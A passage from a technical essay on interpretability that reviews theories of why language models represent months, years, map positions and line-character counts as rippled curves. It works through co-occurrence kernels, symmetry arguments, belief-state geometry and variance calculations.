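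These vectors are parameters of the model, so the helix can't be a by-product of averaging activations over many tokens. Yedidia didn't know why GPT-2 would use a helix rather than a line. One reader of his post suggested that the positions have to stay a certain distance apart and also close to the origin, so the line has to curl up. Gurnee and colleagues later gave a similar explanation. The reader added that looking back a fixed number of tokens should work the same way everywhere in the prompt, and a helix allows this because the same rotation and shift takes any position to the one that many tokens earlier.

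### A hand-picked target

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations "optimal", and in the algebraic model they are, because keeping the top eigenvectors minimizes the total squared error. But that error weights every pair of points equally, and most pairs in a large table are far apart. Next-token prediction might depend more on telling 40 from 41 than on getting the similarity of 40 and 120 exactly right.

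Both models also use a circle, although a line of text has two ends. Gurnee and colleagues chose the circle to avoid complications at the ends, and their appendix gives a version of the forces for an open interval. If we cut the clock between 12 and 1 but keep the same similarities between the remaining neighbours, the eigenvectors are still waves, but they come singly instead of in pairs, and their frequencies rise in steps of half a cycle. Five dimensions keep 74% of the squared length of a point in the middle, but only 54% for a point at either end. Similarity to the first point still falls below zero and recovers further along, so an open interval can ring too, but the pattern varies with position.

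The circle model also omits dilation. In a circulant table, the central peak has the same width at every point, whereas Haiku's widens as the count rises. The Fourier modes are the principal components in the circle model, so both would explain the same variance. In Haiku, the gap between them is up to 10%, which roughly indicates the combined effect of dilation and the curve's two ends.

The most important assumption is the target, in which neighbouring counts should be similar and distant ones unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues posit this target rather than deriving it from the text that Haiku learned from. A target that already had rings would produce a ringing curve even with every dimension available, so the rings in Haiku don't establish that a shortage of dimensions caused them.

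Giving a model more dimensions could help settle this. If the rings come from dropping fast waves, they should move closer together and get shallower with each added dimension, as they do on the clock between five and seven dimensions. Rings that belong to the target should stay where they are once the model has enough dimensions to represent them. Researchers could also measure the target instead of choosing it, which is possible for words because they can count how often words occur near each other.

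## Months and years: deriving curves from word co-occurrence

Karkada and colleagues took their target similarities from word counts in a large text and derived the shape of the curve from them. They tested the result on months, calendar dates, the years 1700 to 2020 and US states. The derived curves ripple even when the model has as many dimensions as it needs, so their derivation is the main alternative to explaining ripples by a shortage of dimensions.

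### From word counts to vectors

Let *P*ᵢ be the probability of word *i* in the text, and *P*ᵢⱼ the probability that a pair of nearby words is *i* and *j*. If the two words occurred independently, *P*ᵢⱼ would equal *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix, *M*\*, measures how far each pair departs from that:

*M*\*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

*M*\* is 0 for a pair of words that co-occurs as often as expected by chance, 1 for a pair that co-occurs three times as often, and −0.67 for a pair that co-occurs half as often. These values are close to the logarithm of *P*ᵢⱼ/(*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ), an older measure called pointwise mutual information, which is 1.10 and −0.69 for the last two pairs. The two measures differ most for pairs that never co-occur, where *M*\* is −2 and the logarithm is minus infinity.

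Karkada and colleagues computed *M*\* for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words of text. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.

The scaled top eigenvectors of the table *M*\* approximate the vectors learned by word2vec, a standard embedding method. Coordinate *μ* of word *i* is Φᵢμ√|Λμ|, where Φ holds the eigenvectors and Λ the eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues therefore skip the training and compute their word embeddings directly from *M*\*. A match between their theory and these embeddings supports their assumptions about *M*\*, but it can't establish that a trained network would behave the same way.

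### Months: a circle for every frequency

The central assumption is *translation symmetry*, which means that the entry for two months depends only on the time between them. January and February should then have about the same entry as November and December. The eigenvectors must be Fourier modes, by the same argument as for the 12-point clock, and the text determines only their sizes.

In Wikipedia, the entries fall roughly exponentially with the gap between two months. The kernel is exp(−|Δ*x*|/*σ*), where Δ*x* is the gap and *σ* sets how quickly the association fades. For months, Karkada and colleagues add up this kernel over successive years, because a mention of January near April may refer to the previous January or the next one. If the year runs from −1 to 1, the month at position *x* has, up to a common scale, the coordinates

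*a*ₙ cos(π*nx*), *a*ₙ sin(π*nx*), for *n* = 1, 2, 3, …, where *a*ₙ = √(2*σ* / (1 + *σ*²π²*n*²)).

Each *n* gives a circle of radius *a*ₙ, and the months go around it *n* times a year. The radius shrinks as *n* grows, so a two-dimensional plot shows the once-a-year circle. Adding a third dimension bends this circle into a saddle, as on the clock. Researchers call this shape a Pringle, after the crisp.

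Suppose the association between months falls by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) every two months, so *σ* is 1/3. The twice-a-year circle then has 39% as much variance as the once-a-year circle. The figure was 80% for the clock in the previous section, which used a hand-picked kernel. The months ripple less than the clock because their association fades more gradually.

An exponential kernel also shows that a curve can ripple without ringing. The coordinates contain waves of every frequency, but in these proportions the waves add up to a fitted association between months that falls steadily up to a gap of half a year.

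### Years: a range with two ends

Historical years don't wrap around, so the clock argument doesn't apply to them. Karkada and colleagues solve this case with a property of the exponential kernel. Subtracting *σ*² times the kernel's second derivative from the kernel gives zero everywhere except for a spike at distance zero. This turns the eigenvector problem into the equation for a vibrating spring, whose solutions are sines and cosines. At each end of the range, the outward slope of the kernel's output must be −1/*σ* times its value, so only certain frequencies are possible.

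On a range from −1 to 1, the odd-numbered components are sines, sin(*k*ₙ*x*), and the even-numbered ones are cosines, cos(*k*ₙ*x*), with their average subtracted. Each wave is scaled to a variance of one and then multiplied by

*a*ₙ = √(2*σ* / (1 + *σ*²*k*ₙ²)).

This is the formula for months with *k*ₙ in place of π*n*. The wavenumbers *k*ₙ are the solutions of

- *k*ₙ = (*n* + 1)π/2 − arctan(*σk*ₙ) for odd *n*
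- *k*ₙ = *n*π/2 + arctan(*k*ₙ / (1 + *σ*(1 + *σ*)*k*ₙ²)) for even *n*.

The unknown *k*ₙ is on both sides, but it is easy to find by guessing a value, computing the right-hand side and repeating with the result. For a made-up kernel that falls by a factor of *e* over a quarter of the range (*σ* = 0.5), this gives:

| Component | Wave | *k*ₙ | Cycles across the range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
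| 1 | sine | 2.29 | 0.73 | 35% |
| 2 | cosine | 3.47 | 1.11 | 20% |
| 3 | sine | 5.09 | 1.62 | 11% |
| 4 | cosine | 6.48 | 2.06 | 7% |
| 5 | sine | 8.10 | 2.58 | 5% |
| 6 | cosine | 9.56 | 3.04 | 3% |

None of the waves completes a whole number of cycles. Since *k*₁ is always greater than π/2, the first coordinate peaks before the end of the range, here 84% of the way along, and then turns back. Plotting it against the second coordinate gives a horseshoe with its tips curled in. About 20% of the variance lies beyond the sixth component, because the exponential kernel has a sharp corner at distance zero, which takes many high-frequency waves to approximate.

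The formulas are exact only for a continuous range and this one kernel. When modeling years, Karkada and colleagues also have to shift the kernel by a constant before fitting it, because distant years co-occur less often than chance, which makes their entries negative. They expect the shift to be harmless, since PCA subtracts the average anyway.

### How well the predictions match

Karkada and colleagues compare the predicted curves and similarity tables with their Wikipedia embeddings and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. They show the match in plots but don't give a score for it. The match looks close, with the months forming a ring and the years an open, bending loop in both the embeddings and the activations.

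Karkada and colleagues also predict Lissajous curves, the figures formed by plotting one wave against another. The year embeddings follow the predicted curves, and so do embeddings of all 365 calendar dates, for which they treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words. Matching these curves is a harder test than finding a ring, because it also checks the frequencies of the faster waves. They also tested linear probes on the years 1900 to 2020, and the training error fell at the predicted rate as they gave the probe more components.

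Several of the mismatches have known causes:

- "May" is out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so Karkada and colleagues leave it out when computing the principal components. In Gemma, a prompt that makes clear the word is a month brings it back towards the circle as it passes through the layers.
- The curve for years has kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers heavily.
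- Gemma reads numbers digit by digit, so it represents years with the same last digit, such as 1735 and 1835, as similar. Similarity therefore rises again at multiples of ten years. This looks like ringing, but it comes from how the model splits text into tokens.

The theory doesn't usually predict the absolute size of the waves. It assumes that *M*\* has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half of the eigenvalues are negative. The embeddings treat negative eigenvalues as positive, so their similarities differ from the entries the kernel was fitted to. According to Karkada and colleagues, the theory still correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves.

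In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Liam Storan, Andreas Tolias and Nina Miolane repeat the analysis on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, and measure how well the theory fits the months. The gap between two months accounts for 87% of the variance in their co-occurrence entries. The theory predicts that the embeddings turn by 30° on the first circle and 60° on the second from one month to the next, and the measured medians are 31° and 66°. Predicted and actual vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels are shuffled.

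If the symmetry were exact, the two directions of each circle would also have equal eigenvalues. Storan and colleagues find 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second, so the symmetry is only approximate. The second circle has 44% as much variance as the first.

The score of 0.96 mostly measures how symmetric the matrix was to begin with. The prediction and the embeddings both come from that matrix, and the prediction replaces each entry with the average over all pairs of months the same distance apart. The comparison with Gemma is more informative, because the derivation does not guarantee that a transformer will reproduce the eigenvectors of a word-pair matrix.

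The states are the weakest test. The theory has no formula for irregularly spaced points, so Karkada and colleagues assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance on the map, chose the two parameters by eye and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, as do those from the word embeddings, Gemma and EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns whole texts into vectors. For Gemma, they had to discard the first component, which mainly separated states with two-token names from the rest.

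Karkada and colleagues cite the character-count curve as one of the rippled curves that motivated their theory, but they don't test that curve. Every experiment in the main text and appendices is about time or place.

### A circle without its own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle of months depends on how often months occur near each other. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, which turns all 144 month–month entries of *M*\* into zeros, and then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors closely matched the original values of those entries.

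The paper's abstract describes the deletion as removing every sentence in which two months occur together, but the experiment edited the co-occurrence matrix instead. This edit is more selective, because removing sentences would also have changed how often months occur near other words.

Those other words preserve the circle. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. "December" and "January" both have to resemble "ski", so they end up resembling each other. In a second test, Karkada and colleagues kept only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month–month entries, and recovered the circle. When they used the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words, the months came out in no clear order. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of non-month words, so using four times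 as many roughly halves it. Even randomly chosen words help, though less than seasonal ones.

A *latent-variable model* explains why the circle is so robust. The latent variable is the time of year *t*, which the text rarely states but which affects many of its words. Each word *i* has a favourite time *t*ᵢ, and its probability at time *t* is

*P*(*i* | *t*) = *P*(*i*)(1 + *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where *g* peaks at zero, declines on both sides and averages zero over the year. The model assumes that two words depend on each other only through the season. Multiplying their probabilities and averaging over the year then gives

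*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)(1 + *K*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ)),

where *K* is the average of *g* times a shifted copy of itself. The terms with a single *g* disappear because *g* averages zero. Translation symmetry is now a result instead of an assumption, although the model has to assume that every word has the same seasonal profile *g* and that favourite times are spread evenly over the year.

Suppose *g* is a cosine wave of height 0.8. Then *K* is a cosine of height 0.32. Two words that peak at the same time of year co-occur 1.32 times as often as chance predicts, and two words that peak half a year apart co-occur 0.68 times as often. A profile this smooth produces a nearly plain circle. In this model, the ripples reflect how sharply word use depends on the season. If words were tied to narrower seasons, *g* would contain faster waves, and so would the embeddings.

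The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. With 1,000 words that follow the cosine profile, the eigenvalue of the once-a-year wave is about 160. Deleting the 144 month–month entries shifts it by less than 5, however many words there are. Karkada and colleagues conclude that the deletion barely changes the leading eigenvectors when the vocabulary is large. They also show that the seasonal waves survive when words differ in other ways, such as gender or number, because those differences occupy separate directions.

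The deletion experiment is relevant to character counts because it shows that other words can determine how points on a curve are arranged, even without a direct record of which points occur together.

### Other symmetries

Storan and colleagues extend the result for months to other symmetric patterns using groups, which are sets of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 12 shifts of the calendar by whole months. They prove that if *M*\* stays the same under every transformation in a group, the embedding coordinates are entries of the group's *irreducible representations*. These are the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the transformations. For calendar shifts, they are Fourier modes, which gives the known result for months.

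Storan and colleagues' first new case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Musicians can shift a chord up or down in pitch (transposition) or mirror it (inversion), and averaging over these transformations preserves 82% of the variance in the chord statistics. The theory then predicts two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords, in the order of the circle of fifths. The chord embeddings match this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The second case is the night sky, where the counterparts of Fourier modes are spherical harmonics, the natural waves on a sphere. Other researchers had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere, and Storan and colleagues find the expected faster harmonics in five of the seven models.

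The theorems apply to word embeddings, and the evidence from neural networks is less direct. ChordBERT, a small transformer for chord sequences, matches the predicted rings with a similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. But Storan and colleagues estimated the kernel for that prediction from ChordBERT's own activations, so the test shows that the activations are symmetric but not that the symmetry came from the training data.

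For the sky, they did look for the pattern in text. In text8, how often two objects occur together has almost no relation to how close they are in the sky (correlation 0.01). Four of the 24 astronomy books they examined passed a test for such a relation, and embeddings from those four match the true positions with a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.92 for activations from Mistral Large 2. They suggest that the gap comes from having too little text, since their simulations reach the model's level with 32 to 64 times as much. That is plausible, but they used only the books that already showed a relation between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky.

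These theorems also don't cover ranges with two ends. They require that, for any two words, some transformation carries one to the other while leaving the set as a whole unchanged. Shifting every month forward by one leaves the set of months unchanged, but shifting every year forward pushes the last year off the end. For ranges with two ends, the explicit formulas are still the ones Karkada and colleagues derived for the exponential kernel.

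### Distance along the curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) instead take a curve in the activations as given and ask what distances along it mean. They assume that each value of a quantity corresponds to one point on the curve, with nearby values at nearby points. They also assume that, for values a small distance *d* apart, the cosine similarity between their representations is a smooth, decreasing function *g* of *d*².

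From these assumptions they prove that the length of any path along the curve is √(−2*g*′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path in the quantity itself. Two vectors of length one have a squared distance of 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which is about −2*g*′(0)*d*² for small *d*. Every small step is therefore stretched by the same factor, and so is the whole path. On a plain circle, the cosine of a small angle *d* is about 1 − *d*²/2, so the factor is 1. If half of the squared length belongs to a wave three times as fast, the factor rises to 2.24. Such ripples lengthen the curve evenly, so distances along it stay proportional to distances in the quantity. The result depends only on similarity at short range, so it holds even if similarity rings at long range.

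Modell and colleagues tested the theory on colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. They estimated the distance between points along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links on the shortest route. The correlation with true distance was 0.97 for dates and weaker for colours.

The points for individual years were almost perfectly in order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. A logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 came out, fitted the distances much better, with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910.

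This conflicts with the translation symmetry that Karkada and colleagues report for years, under which all decades should be equally long. The two results come from different texts, models and ranges of years, and Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed. Both could be partly right if similarity depends only on distance along a logarithmic scale. The years would then be unevenly spaced points on a symmetric line, and the formulas for *k*ₙ, which assume even spacing, would no longer hold exactly.

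The two theories also disagree about very short distances. An exponential kernel isn't a smooth function of *d*², because it has a corner at zero. Near the corner, the distance between two vectors grows as the square root of *d*. If you halve the spacing between points, each step is about 0.71 times as long and there are twice as many steps, so the path becomes about 1.41 times as long. Repeating this lengthens the path without limit, so the theorem about lengths doesn't apply. Keeping only a few waves removes the corner and makes the theories compatible.

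Modell and colleagues also offer a reason for the extra bends that doesn't involve text. A network's layers mostly take weighted sums of activations. If the curve is an arc, a weighted sum can recover little more than the value itself. A curve that winds through more dimensions lets the next layer recover more complicated functions of the value. They don't derive a particular shape from this idea or calculate any curve from text statistics.

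### When more dimensions remove the circle

Karkada and colleagues study models trained to reproduce word-pair statistics. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, instead study an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The input records which of 10,000 words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Each word *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ. To estimate whether word *i* was present, the network sums the dot products of *w*ᵢ with the directions of all the words in the passage, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero.

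When a model has fewer dimensions than words to represent, the words interfere with each other's estimates. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues mostly studied unrelated features, for which this interference is noise, but noticed that correlated features sometimes merge in a way that resembles PCA. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help when words are correlated. For example, if a passage contains "December", a higher estimate for "Christmas" is usually correct.

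For an autoencoder without the step that removes negative values, the best solution is known exactly and keeps the top principal components of the data. Months then form a circle for the same reason as before. This solution also has smaller weights. With 1,000 dimensions, its squared weights add up to 1,000, compared with 10,000 if each of the 10,000 words had a direction of length one. Language models are commonly trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours this solution.

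For the full network, Prieto and colleagues have experiments but no complete theory. They trained it on 12 artificial features with cyclic correlations and varied the number of dimensions. With fewer than six, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12, each had its own direction. When they trained it on Wikipedia, the months formed a circle in 1,000 dimensions. With more dimensions, the circle disappeared, but Roman numerals stayed in order.

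In the theory of Karkada and colleagues, by contrast, the curve remains even when every dimension is available, because word embeddings are trained to reproduce the association between January and February, which doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. An autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct which words were present, and with enough dimensions it does that best by keeping them all separate. Correlations in text can therefore cause a curve that disappears when the model has more dimensions, which complicates using added dimensions to test whether crowding is responsible.

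Prieto and colleagues also describe curves that appear when inputs are uncorrelated, meaning that no pair occurs together more often than any other. They trained one network on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and another to give the compass direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. The first network still arranged the numbers in circles, and the second learned a map. A linear probe trained on some of the cities located the rest with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions in its representations that carry the coordinates reduced the second network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%, about as good as guessing among four compass directions.

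They call these *value-coding* features. The network represents a number because it has to calculate with it, and the points form a circle or a map because the underlying values are arranged that way. The network only has to detect words like the months in their autoencoder, and they attribute the circle those words form to correlations and limited capacity.

This limits what word-pair statistics can explain, but it doesn't show that the geometry is independent of the data, because the correct answers in both tasks still follow a regular pattern. In modular addition, for example, raising one of the two numbers by one always moves the answer by one. These tasks lack the statistic in *M*\*, which is how often two inputs occur together. Like the city coordinates, the character count is a value that a model needs for a calculation, in this case the comparison with the line width.

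## What the statistical theory predicts for character counts

Karkada and colleagues derived the curves for months and years from *M*\*, which has one row per word and therefore no rows for character counts. Using their theory to predict a curve for counts requires choosing another statistic of text that makes some counts more alike than others, and this choice largely determines the prediction.

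The most literal replacement, labelling every token with its character count and tabulating how often two counts occur near each other, would make counts at the end of a line neighbours of counts at the start. In text wrapped at 40 characters, for example, a token at count 39 usually comes just before the first token of the next line. The curve would therefore close into a loop, at a different count for every line width. Three other statistics are more promising.

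### Words that prefer certain counts

In the latent-variable model of Karkada and colleagues, the hidden time of year makes some words more likely and others less likely. The character count could play the same role if some words were more common at particular positions in the line, as "ski" is more common in winter.

A few word statistics depend on position in the line, but only near the start or end of a line. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to how early the previous line stopped. If a line ends eight characters before the limit, the next word must have at least eight characters, because a shorter one would have fit. Long words are therefore more common at the start of a line than in the text as a whole. Suppose half of all words take up three characters with their space and half take up nine. A nine-character word is three times as likely to run over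 the limit, so about three quarters of lines start with one. Near the end of a line, short words are more common because only they fit.

Away from the ends of a line, a word's probability barely changes with the character count. On a line of 150 characters, for example, "river" is about as likely at count 60 as at count 90. The seasonal profile *g* would therefore be close to zero over most of the range, and the middle counts would all be represented by nearly the same point.

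The circle of months remained after the months' own entries were removed because so many other words vary with the season, but few words depend on the character count. Real source code and email have more regularities, such as indentation and quotation marks, but these too occur mostly at the start of the line.

### Which tokens can come next

Another approach compares contexts instead of words. A context is all the text before a given token, and two contexts are similar if the same tokens can follow them. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) works out what this implies for a model's final activations. It uses a table *S* with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token follows that context somewhere in the training data and 0 otherwise. If we subtract each column's average from its entries, the dot products between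 columns approximate those between the contexts' final activations.

If two contexts have the same set of possible next tokens, their activations converge to the same direction as training continues, even if those tokens have different frequencies in the two contexts. Zhao and colleagues call this *subspace collapse*. The frequencies are still encoded in a separate set of directions, but the component of the activations along those directions stops growing while the rest continues to grow.

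A made-up vocabulary of six tokens shows what this does to the count. Five are words that take up one to five characters, and the sixth is the newline. A word can come next only if it fits, and a newline can come next only if some word wouldn't fit. The cosine similarities between a context in the middle of a line and contexts nearer its end are then:

| Characters remaining | Possible next tokens | Similarity to the middle of the line |
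|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | all five words | 1 |
| 4 | four words, newline | −0.20 |
| 3 | three words, newline | −0.32 |
| 2 | two words, newline | −0.45 |
| 1 | one word, newline | −0.63 |
| 0 | newline | −1 |

All contexts with five or more characters remaining have the same vector, whether the count is 10 or 100. The theory therefore gives a short curve for the last few characters remaining and a single point for all higher counts.

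Averaging over line widths does not recover the character count either. Across the 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters, with the same amount of text at each, the share of tokens with fewer than five characters remaining is about 12% at count 20, 9% at count 50 and 11% at count 100. It rises to 18% at count 125, where few widths are left. Counts 20 and 100 have almost the same chance of a newline, but they are far apart on Haiku's curve.

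Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, split the centred table into components, much as PCA does, and argue that a model learns the components with the most variance first. In a small dataset of sentences about organisms, the largest component separated plants from animals, and the next one mainly separated mammals from other animals. For line breaking, the theory suggests that a model would learn whether a line is near its end before it learned finer distinctions.

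The theory makes two strong assumptions: that training can set each context's vector freely, without the constraints of a real network, and that there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Zhao and colleagues' main test meets the second condition, with 128 dimensions for 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, but Gemma 2 2B does not, with 2,304 dimensions for 256,000 tokens. The theory describes the last layer, whereas Haiku's count curve comes from layer 2, so the two don't contradict each other. If the theory holds approximately in large models, the vectors for different mid-line counts should become more alike towards the output.

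### Overlapping estimates of the count

A model needs the count in the middle of a line because of what comes later in the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this kind of information. They generated data from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer can't see the state but can keep a probability for each one, called a *belief state*. If *η* is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and *T*⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting token *x* while moving from one state to another, the new belief after *x* is

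*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ / (*ηT*⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

Their simplest example repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. An observer who starts with no information and sees "01" knows that a random bit comes next. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the next token is the 0 or the 1 of the cycle. Both observers give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, but they have different beliefs about where they are in the cycle, so they make different predictions for the token after that.

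To test whether transformers keep such distinctions, Shai and colleagues trained one on sequences made of two random bits followed by a third that depends on both. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. They fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs and compared distances. The distances in the model matched the true distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The last layer alone wasn't enough to recover the beliefs, so they had to combine the activations of all layers. This is compatible with subspace collapse, and with a count that is clear in early layers and fades later.

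For line breaking, the hidden state includes the character count. Reading a four-character token moves the belief up by four, and a newline resets it. An ideal observer who knows the length of every token always puts all its probability on one count, so any two different beliefs are equally far apart. The beliefs therefore form 150 separate points whose distances don't reflect the order of the counts, and six principal components would capture only 4% of their variance.

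Uncertainty turns these points into a curve. Suppose the model's probability distribution over counts is a bell curve around the true count, with a standard deviation of *s* characters. The distributions for nearby counts overlap, and those for counts *d* characters apart have a cosine similarity of exp(−*d*²/4*s*²). With *s* = 5, the size of the probe's error in Haiku, the similarity is 0.78 at a distance of five characters, 0.37 at ten and 0.02 at twenty. This decline resembles the target Gurnee and colleagues picked by hand.

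Six components would hold roughly 64% of this curve's variance, or 81% if averaging over tokens blurs the beliefs by another five characters. Haiku's six components hold 95%. This mismatch doesn't refute the theory of Shai and colleagues, which predicts which distinctions the model keeps but not how much variance each one gets. They claim that a linear map can recover the beliefs from the activations, and such a map may stretch some directions and shrink others.

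A bigger difficulty for the text-statistics theory is that the overlap kernel measures the model's counting errors, which depend on the network as well as on the text. Taking this kernel as given therefore means assuming part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

The line width is also part of the hidden state. In the 28-width dataset, 2,310 combinations of count and width are possible, so a joint belief could take up 2,309 dimensions, while separate beliefs about count and width need 176. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers put conditionally independent factors of the data in orthogonal subspaces. When the data don't separate exactly into such factors, the models still start with separate representations and add dimensions later. Count and width don't separate exactly, because the count can't exceed the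 width and a newline depends on both. The features in Haiku that respond to one range of counts but favour certain line widths could be such additions, though nobody has tested this.

### The variance in six waves

If some statistic gives character counts the same exponential kernel that fits months and years, the formulas for a range with two ends predict how much of the variance six components hold. That prediction can be compared with the 95% they hold in Haiku. The numbers below are new calculations from those formulas, not published results.

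The first six components can hold at most 90.7% of the variance. The variance of component *n* is proportional to 1/(1 + *σ*²*k*ₙ²). A shorter correlation moves variance into the faster waves, so the first six hold the most when *σ* is very large and similarity fades very slowly. In that limit, both conditions on the wavenumbers give *k*ₙ = *n*π/2, and the variances fall as 1/*n*². The sum of 1/*n*² over all components is π²/6, or 1.645, and the first six terms add up to 1.491, or 90.7% of the total. Using 150 separate counts instead of a continuous range doesn't change the figure.

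The same formula also appears outside language. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), a study of influenza evolution, finds that the first *k* components of a random walk in infinitely many dimensions account for (6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + … + 1/*k*²) of the variance. The formulas match because, when an exponential kernel decays slowly, the squared distance between two points is proportional to the difference between their counts, just as the squared distance between two points on a random walk is, on average, proportional to the number of steps between them. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that the components of such a walk are cosines, and that any two of them trace a Lissajous curve. Lissajous curves for the count would therefore be weak evidence that text statistics produced them.

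Haiku's 95% exceeds the maximum for the exponential kernel, but this may not rule the kernel out, because the 95% describes averages. Among tokens at count 60, the model may represent some as 55 and others as 65, so the mean for count 60 averages over a stretch of the underlying curve. Averaging flattens tight bends more than gentle ones. If the counting error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 characters, component *n* keeps a fraction exp(−(5π*n*/150)²) of its variance. The first component loses 1%, the sixth 33% and the tenth 67%, which raises the first six components' share of the total variance to 97.7%, above Haiku's 95%.

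The table gives the share for two errors and two correlation lengths. The shorter length is 37.5 characters, a quarter of the range, and the correlation falls by a factor of *e* over that distance.

| Counting error | Very long correlation | Correlation of 37.5 characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 80% |
| 3 characters | 96% | 90% |
| 5 characters | 98% | 95% |

These figures are based on evenly spaced, equally weighted counts with the same error everywhere. They leave out the effect of the blur at the ends of the range, where a count of 2 can't be mistaken for −3. The size of the error is also uncertain, because the probe itself may cause part of its five-character error.

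Within those limits, the measured 95% share neither confirms nor refutes an exponential kernel, because one could choose a correlation length or an error to match it. The share also changes with the range of counts researchers plot.

### Similarity that depends on position

All of these kernels assume translation symmetry, which dilation breaks in Haiku's count curve. Researchers could measure how much by using the test that *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* applies to months, replacing every cosine similarity with the average over all pairs of counts the same distance apart. If the averages kept about as much of the variance as they do for months (87%), dilation would be a modest correction. The small gap between Fourier modes and principal components in Haiku suggests that it is, but nobody has published the percentage for character counts.

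Rescaling the count axis might restore the symmetry. If the counting error grows with the count, distance should be measured in units of the local error, which compresses the high counts by an amount that depends on the source of the error. If the errors in the model's estimates of token length are independent, they partly cancel and their total grows as the square root of the count, so the symmetry would hold on a square-root axis. If all the estimates are off by the same percentage, the total error grows in proportion to the count, and the symmetry would hold on a logarithmic axis.

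These possibilities are easy to tell apart. Set the error to 5 characters at count 75 in each case, and ask which count is as similar to 75 as 20 is to 10:

| Axis | Error at count 10 | Error at count 150 | Count as similar to 75 as 20 is to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| Square root | 1.8 | 7.1 | 99 |
| Logarithm | 0.7 | 10 | 150 |

A pure logarithm would also spread counts 1 to 12 over half the curve's length, which seems extreme for a model that has to place line breaks at 80 or 100 characters. A softer version, such as one that adds a constant to the count before taking the logarithm, would compress the range less but would add one more adjustable number.

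Rescaling makes the theory harder to refute. Any smooth curve that doesn't cross itself can be rescaled so that neighbouring points are equally far apart, because one can mark off equal lengths along it. Even spacing after such a rescaling is therefore no evidence for the theory. Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale for years only after the plain one had failed, so the result supports the theory less than a successful prediction would.

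The rescaled theory still makes testable predictions. The 149 gaps between neighbouring counts fix the axis, and the similarities of the remaining 11,026 pairs must then depend only on distance along it. Researchers could run a stricter test by fixing the axis from the probe's error at each count and then predicting the similarities. They would have to compute the eigenvectors numerically, because the counts would be unevenly spaced on the new axis.

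### Measurements that could decide

The most useful step would be to measure a kernel from text before looking at any activations, as Karkada and colleagues did in their work on calendar months and years. For character counts, a reasonable candidate is the distribution of distances to the next newline at each count, for a fixed line width. Two counts would be similar if their lines tend to end after about the same number of further characters. Unlike the next token, this statistic separates counts in the middle of the line. Fixing the kernel, the axis and the counting error in advance would leave nothing to adjust after looking at the activations.

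The components' individual variances would say more than their total. Three different kernels can all put about 95% of the variance in six components:

| Component | Exponential, very long correlation, 3-character error | Exponential, correlation of 37.5 characters, 5-character error | Bell-shaped overlap, *s* = 10.5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 43% | 27% |
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 23% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 18% |
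| 4 | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| 5 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 6 | 2% | 3% | 5% |

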